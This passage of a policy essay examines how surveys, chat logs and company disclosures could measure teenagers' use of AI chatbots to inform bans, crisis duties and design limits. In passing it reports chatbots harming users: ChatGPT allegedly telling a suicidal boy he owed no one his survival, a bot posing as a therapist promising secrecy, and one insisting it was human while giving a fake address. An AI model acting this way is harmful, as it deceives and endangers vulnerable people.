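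Other federal bills rest on claims about emotional use without percentages. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026 because of concern about children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Representative Becca Balint introduced the Addictive Design Act. It would bar companies from offering minors features that foster emotional dependence, including typing bubbles and avatars, and fine violators up to $5,000 per affected minor, according to *US Bill Targets Addictive AI Chatbots for Minors* (2026).

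States have moved faster, with nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By June at least seven states had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation. California's law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), dates from October 2025 and contains no estimate of how many people use companion chatbots.

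The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is trying to collect better numbers. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. Such studies have no specific law enforcement purpose, according to an FTC press release. Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, told MLex in June 2026 that the policy debate relied mainly on anecdotes and prominent incidents, and that company data was arriving. He expected to publish a report "sometime next year", although these studies usually take about five years.

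The Jed Foundation also presented figures to Congress at a briefing on July 21, 2026, for more than 200 congressional staff, policymakers, researchers and others. The foundation's preview said that some students use AI "in ways that replace human interaction or support", and cited as evidence the shares who used AI for advice and for companionship. Neither figure measures replacement. A student who asks ChatGPT for advice on making up with a friend, for example, is trying to preserve a human relationship. Zainab Okolo, who led the briefing, drew the modest conclusion that the findings showed an urgent need to understand AI's effect on mental health. Stephanie Haridopolos, from the Surgeon General's office, called for "urgent action to protect children".

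Common Sense Media had used its own survey in much the same way, arguing that widespread adoption called for urgent action and "clear, enforceable guardrails". The percentages may not have changed many votes. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves attended both the launch of the GUARD Act and the committee vote, and their stories were probably more persuasive than any survey.

### Which number each decision needs

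A ban, a duty to respond to crises and a limit on design need different numbers.

| Decision | Numbers that would inform it | Nearest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban some chatbots for minors | Share of each age group using each product in the past month, and what for | About 2 to 3 percent of children on any one companion app (Aura, Ofcom) |
| Make companies respond to crises | How many users have crisis conversations, and how often the chatbot responds badly | 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users expressing suicidal intent (OpenAI) |
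| Restrict design features | Share of heavy or dependent users, how they fare over time, and what each feature does | A one-year follow-up of 439 Character.AI users (Zhang and colleagues) |

#### A ban for minors

A ban's reach depends on which products it covers. In Aura's records, at most 6.5 percent of children used any of the seven leading companion apps, so a ban limited to such apps would affect few children. It would also miss much of the emotional use, since most children who sought support for sadness or worry turned to ChatGPT. A ban that included ChatGPT would reach several times as many children, most of whom mainly want help with homework.

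ITIF describes the GUARD Act's target as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. The number of children affected could change by a factor of ten depending on whether general-purpose chatbots fit that description. Common Sense Media's 72 percent figure can't narrow that range, because the organization didn't publish which products the teens had in mind.

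"Ever used" is also a poor measure of whether a ban worked. A fifteen-year-old who used Character.AI before the ban would still truthfully answer yes at seventeen. Even if every child stopped on the first day, the share of 13- to 17-year-olds who had ever used a companion would take five years to reach zero, as those who had tried one turned 18. The share who had used one in the past month would reach zero within a month.

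#### A duty to respond to crises

For a crisis duty, the number of people harmed depends on two rates multiplied together. OpenAI's figure implies that at least 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent to ChatGPT. If the chatbot responded badly to 1 percent of them, that would be

1,200,000 × 0.01 = 12,000 people a week,

and if it responded badly to 10 percent, 120,000. A regulator who knows only the first rate can't tell these apart. A survey can't supply either rate very well, because suicidal conversations are rare and a respondent may not know that a reply was dangerous.

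#### Limits on design

Time spent is easier to measure than dependence, but an average doesn't show how many people are heavy users. California requires companies to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours of continuing conversation. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office, in a filing in Character.AI's bankruptcy, put typical use at an average of two hours a day. Everyone might spend two hours a day, in which case nobody would see a reminder, or half of users might spend ten minutes and the other half nearly four hours. The few British children in Ofcom's panel who visited Character.AI spent about 11 minutes on each day they used it, so a reminder after three hours would hardly ever reach them.

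Heavy use does not always mean harm. A girl who writes a fantasy novel with a chatbot every evening may be happy, while a boy who uses one for ten minutes each night may be unable to sleep without it. To find out who comes to harm, researchers need to follow heavy and light users for a year or more, measuring their well-being, friendships and dependence, the last with a tested scale, at each interview.

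Even that wouldn't show whether a typing bubble makes anyone dependent. A company could find out by switching the bubble off for a random half of its adult users and following both halves. Companies routinely run such experiments to see what keeps people using a product. The FTC has ordered the seven companies to describe any research they know of on links between their products and harm or time spent, and its definition of research includes these experiments. The agency's report could contain the best evidence yet on the effects of design, if the companies tested the features that legislators want to restrict.

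### A short set of questions

Surveys can do most for the first decision, and they would be more useful if several organisations asked the same questions. The following set would take most respondents two or three minutes. Everyone first reads this introduction:

"These questions are about AI chatbots. A chatbot is an app, website or feature that writes or talks back to you. Only the research team will see your answers."

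1. **Product.** "In the past 30 days, have you used any of these?" Respondents answer yes or no for ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI, PolyBuzz, Replika and "any other AI chatbot", with a space for the name.
2. **Purpose.** "In the past 30 days, have you done any of these with an AI chatbot?" The answers are "Yes, I have" and "No, I have not", and the items come in random order:
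   - "Got help with schoolwork or a job"
   - "Told it that you were feeling sad, worried, angry or lonely"
   - "Asked it for advice about a personal problem, such as trouble with family or friends"
   - "Talked to it for company"
   - "Acted out a story with it, where one or both of you played a character"
3. **Frequency.** After each yes: "On how many of the past 7 days did you do this?" The answers run from 0 to 7.
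4. **Product for that purpose.** After each yes except schoolwork: "Which chatbot did you use most for this?"
5. **Relationship.** "Do you think of any AI chatbot as a friend?" and "Do you think of any AI chatbot as a boyfriend, girlfriend or romantic partner?" Respondents answer yes or no to each.

The fifteen-year-old who asked ChatGPT whether she was a bad daughter would report using ChatGPT and seeking advice about a personal problem, answer "one day" for the past week, and say no to both relationship questions. She would count as an emotional user but not a companion user. A boy who talks to a Character.AI wizard every evening could say yes to company, to acting out a story, or to both, without having to choose a main reason.

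The purpose items name things people do, so respondents don't have to decide whether a conversation was "support". The role-play item lets people report fiction, which they might otherwise report as company. The schoolwork item is for comparison. If a new survey finds 10 points more emotional use and 10 points more schoolwork than the last one, the sample or the format has probably changed.

Questions 2 and 3 together give three measures: people who reported any use in the past month, people who reported use on at least one day in the past week, and people who reported use on all seven days. Question 4 matters most for a ban because it connects the purpose of use to the product used.

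Everybody answers questions 1, 2 and 5, including people who say they have used none of the products. This takes non-users about half a minute, and it picks up teenagers who talk to My AI but didn't recognise the name on the list. Every published percentage can then have the same base, everyone surveyed in the age group. Percentages based only on chatbot users can go in a second, labelled column.

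For privacy, a parent should give permission first, and the teenager should then get a separate link on their own phone. A final question, "Could anyone else see your answers?", would let researchers check whether teenagers who said yes reported less emotional or companion use. The last screen should give a helpline number, since a few respondents will have just been thinking about a very distressing time.

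This wording has weaknesses too. "For company" may mean different things to different people, as "companion" does. The product list will age quickly, and Character.AI may not exist in its present form by the time the questions are used. Some respondents may answer the two relationship questions jokingly. Interviewing a dozen teenagers about what they took each item to mean would reveal the worst problems before researchers pay for a thousand answers.

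### Testing the wording on random halves

A split-ballot experiment would then show how far the new wording moves the figure. Suppose a survey gives half its respondents Pew's phrase, "Get emotional support or advice", and the other half "Discussed your feelings or personal problems", with the same answers and the same 30 days. If the true results would be 12 and 18 percent, the number of people needed in each half is

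*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.1476) / 0.0036 = 551.

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Around 550 people per half is therefore enough for a simple random sample.

Weighting raises the number. Pew's 1,458 teens were about as informative as 880 chosen at random, so a survey with similar weights would need

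551 × 1,458 / 880 = 913 per half,

or a little over 1,800 teenagers in all. Had Pew split its own sample, it would still have had about a 70 percent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers who only want to know whether the wording matters can also compare the halves without weights. They need fewer people, but the result then describes the sample and may not hold for all teenagers.

Detecting larger effects takes few respondents. If the two versions really gave 12 and 38 percent, the gap between Pew's survey and Common Sense Media's AI census, the same formula gives 40 people per half, a small fraction of either organisation's sample.

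To separate the effect of wording from that of answer format, a survey needs four groups, one for each combination of the two phrases and the two formats (yes-or-no answers or a scale from "never" to "daily"). The same 1,800 teenagers can test both effects, because half still get each phrase and half still get each format. The scale might also raise the figure for one phrase more than for the other. Testing for that takes about four times as many people for an effect of the same size, and most organisations would reasonably skip it.

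The experiment would show that two wordings produce different estimates, but researchers need to know what respondents typed to chatbots to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Linking answers to logs

In a linked study, people answer the survey and then agree to share their chat records for the same 30 days. It could work like this:

1. Researchers survey a random sample and invite everyone, whatever they answered, to take part in the second stage.
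2. Those who agree export their history from each chatbot they use. A record of which apps they opened shows whether they have forgotten one.
3. A classifier with published instructions labels the conversations using the same categories as the survey.
4. Trained readers check some of the conversations, including many that the classifier didn't flag, so that the researchers can correct for its errors.
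5. The researchers compare each person's answers with their own logs.

Comparing survey answers with chat logs shows how often users falsely deny use and how often non-users falsely claim it. Almost every survey of chatbot use lacks these two error rates. The comparison only works for a recent period, because people delete chats and change accounts, so researchers can't check answers to "have you ever" questions against logs.

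The main difficulty is numbers. About one in five participants in the Character.AI study donated their chats. If one in five of 1,500 surveyed teenagers did so, the study would have 300 sets of logs. With emotional use at 12 percent, only 36 of those teenagers would have had an emotional conversation. If 30 percent of the 36 had denied it in the survey, the margin of error on that 30 percent would be

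1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 36) = 0.15,

so the true rate could be anywhere from 15 to 45 percent. The estimate for the other 264 would be much better, about 3 percent give or take 2. Researchers could improve the first estimate by inviting extra teenagers who use chatbots heavily, who are likelier to have had such conversations, and counting each of them for less in the results.

The survey also helps researchers adjust for differences between people who share their chats and people who refuse, because both groups have answered it. If 10 percent of those who refused and 20 percent of those who shared had reported emotional use, the researchers could correct for the logs overstating it. They couldn't correct for a teenager who hid emotional use in the survey and then refused to share the logs.

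### What companies have to disclose

Companies could avoid the problem of refusals by counting all of their users, but the law asks them for very little. SB 243 applies to anyone who offers Californians a chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship. Starting on July 1, 2027, these companies must report three things each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

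- how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
- their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal thoughts expressed by users
- their protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions.

The office will publish data from the reports. The first will cover 2026.

The count of referrals could easily mislead. Suppose two companies each have a million users, who express suicidal thoughts in 10,000 conversations a year. One company's software recognises 9,000 of these conversations and the other's recognises 1,000, and both issue a referral each time. The second company will look nine times safer on the state's website, although it has missed nine crises out of ten. If the first company improved its software, its published count would rise and make it look less safe.

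The law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have, so nobody will be able to turn the count of referrals into a rate. It doesn't separate minors from adults or specify whether to count only Californians. One person could account for a dozen referrals in a week. The state's office can't collect the missing numbers in the same report, because under the bill that report "shall include only the information listed". Companies must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they don't have to report what they measured.

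An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot brought up the subject itself, according to a California Legislature analysis. An analysis for the California State Assembly adds that companies would have had to submit to regular outside audits and publish a summary. In a later California Legislature analysis, the number of referrals replaces both counts, and the final law requires no audits. Losing the second count matters most, because a count of referrals doesn't capture cases where a chatbot encourages a suicidal user.

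The FTC asked far better questions in its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), which requires each company to report how many people used each product daily and monthly, by age group, for every month since January 2022. Companies must also give the median, 75th and 95th percentiles for sessions per day, minutes per session, and minutes per day and month. If the 95th percentile for session length were 90 minutes, fewer than one session in twenty would last long enough to trigger California's three-hour reminder. Commissioner Holyoak also expected to learn how common sexually themed interactions with minors are (*Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2025).

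The order still leaves gaps:

- It defines a companion product as one that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice *or* entertainment. A boy who uses ChatGPT only for algebra will count as a user of a companion product, so the monthly totals won't measure companion use any better than the 72 percent did.
- Each company decides what counts as a chat session, although it has to explain its definition.
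- Someone who uses ChatGPT and My AI appears in two companies' totals, and nobody can remove the overlap without asking people.
- The seven companies don't include the maker of PolyBuzz, the most used companion app in Aura's records.
- The oldest age group is 25 and over. Scott and Gillibrand (2026), two senators, have asked the FTC to examine risks to older adults, after a man whose focus had suffered from a stroke received a fake address from a chatbot that insisted it was a real person. These figures will put a man like him in the same group as a twenty-six-year-old.

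The public may also see little of the detail, because the FTC publishes confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. The FTC's inquiry is a single study of seven companies. Ferguson told MLex that he chose only a few to avoid describing an industry that had already changed, but one of them, Character Technologies, is now in bankruptcy.

A regular report could build on the FTC's questions. For each product, month and age group, a company would report the number of users, the same percentiles of time spent, and the share of users with at least one conversation in each of a few fixed categories, such as emotional support, companionship, role-play and suicidal crisis. It would also report each category's share of conversations. For each category, it would give its classifier's sensitivity and specificity and the number of conversations checked by human reviewers, so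 that readers could correct the figures for classification errors. For suicidal crises, it would also report how many chatbot replies reviewers judged to have failed the company's own protocol.

An outside auditor would have to draw the sample, because a company that chose its own could truthfully report finding no missed crises. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a suicidal crisis and the classifier catches 90 percent of them, only about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is a missed crisis. An auditor who read 1,000 unflagged conversations at random would probably find none. Auditors should therefore read mostly conversations that the classifier scored as borderline, along with some random ones, and weight the results to represent all conversations.

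### Privacy, cost and who writes the categories

When a company goes bankrupt, the intimate chats it has stored can be put up for sale, as is happening with Character.AI. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that an unidentified bidder has offered $10 million for the platform and nearly all of its private consumer data, including the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. That is less than 50 cents per account. Forty-two attorneys general have objected, and the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised a tester that anything shared "stays just between you and me".

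Parents who read that story have good reason to refuse a researcher who asks for their child's chats. Counting what companies already hold adds less risk, because a report can contain only totals. A linked study makes new copies, so it should make as few as possible. The classifier could run on the teenager's own phone and send back only a summary, such as two conversations about feelings on two different days. But then nobody could check it for mistakes, so a smaller group would have to agree to let trained readers see some of their conversations. Researchers should delete those conversations soon after, and the consent form should rule out any sale or reuse.

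Parental consent creates another problem. If parents could see the chats, teenagers with something to hide would stay out, and they are the people researchers most need to study. Researchers should promise that parents won't see anything unless a life is in immediate danger, and explain this exception before anyone joins.

Cost is a weaker objection. An organisation that already runs a survey can split it for little more than the cost of writing the second version. The Character.AI researchers paid donors $24 each, so paying 300 people would cost $7,200, though recruitment, software and trained readers would cost much more. Large companies already classify their users' messages, but small ones may struggle with audits. A law could exempt small companies, but it should set the threshold by number of users, not revenue. Character.AI is bankrupt, but according to the court filing that Smalley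 describes, it has 12 million monthly users worldwide.

Stopping companies from shaping the categories is harder. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports for NPR that technology companies are trying to get states to exempt some of their key products from safety rules. If a law on companion chatbots leaves out general-purpose ones, the companies that make those will have nothing to report, no matter how many teenagers confide in their chatbots. California's definition is fairly hard to avoid because it exempts work and customer service bots only if people use them for nothing else. ChatGPT seems to qualify as a companion chatbot under it, though a court may have to decide.

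Regulators should therefore write the categories themselves and publish the instructions for applying them, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with theirs. They could also have people label a few thousand conversations and require every company to run its classifier on them. Some of these conversations would have to stay secret, because companies might tune their classifiers to any they had seen. Regulators can write bad categories too, as the FTC's definition of a companion shows, but anyone can challenge a published definition.

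### Acting before the numbers are in

Some harms are serious enough that lawmakers may not want to wait for better measurements. The *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) begins with Adam Raine, who killed himself at sixteen after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly told him that he didn't owe anyone his survival. Lawmakers don't need to know what share of teenagers use chatbots to conclude that a chatbot shouldn't say that to a suicidal boy. MLex counts at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies.

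This argument seems right for a duty to respond to crises. Such a duty places almost no burden on other users, and it would be worth having even if crises were ten times rarer than OpenAI's figures suggest. Regulators mainly need to know how often responses fail, and they can start measuring that after the law takes effect.

A ban is different because it also affects children who were in no danger. ITIF argues that many companions can help minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Supporters of a ban can answer that a few deaths outweigh a great deal of convenience. How much children would lose under a ban depends on how many of them use each product and what they get from it. Lawmakers can reasonably decide without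 knowing this, but they should recognise that they are guessing about the loss.

They should also have someone measure use before a ban starts, because nobody can measure that baseline properly afterwards. Suppose 6 percent of minors use companion apps in a month and a ban cuts that to 4 percent. Detecting the change takes about 1,900 people in each survey, or roughly 3,100 with weights like Pew's, which is more than twice the size of Pew's teen sample. Surveys alone might still give the wrong answer, because teenagers have a new reason to deny using the apps once they are illegal for them. The reported figure could fall by a third while actual use stayed the same. Phone records, collected from the same kinds of families before and after the ban, would show whether children had stopped using the apps, moved to ChatGPT or just stopped admitting use.
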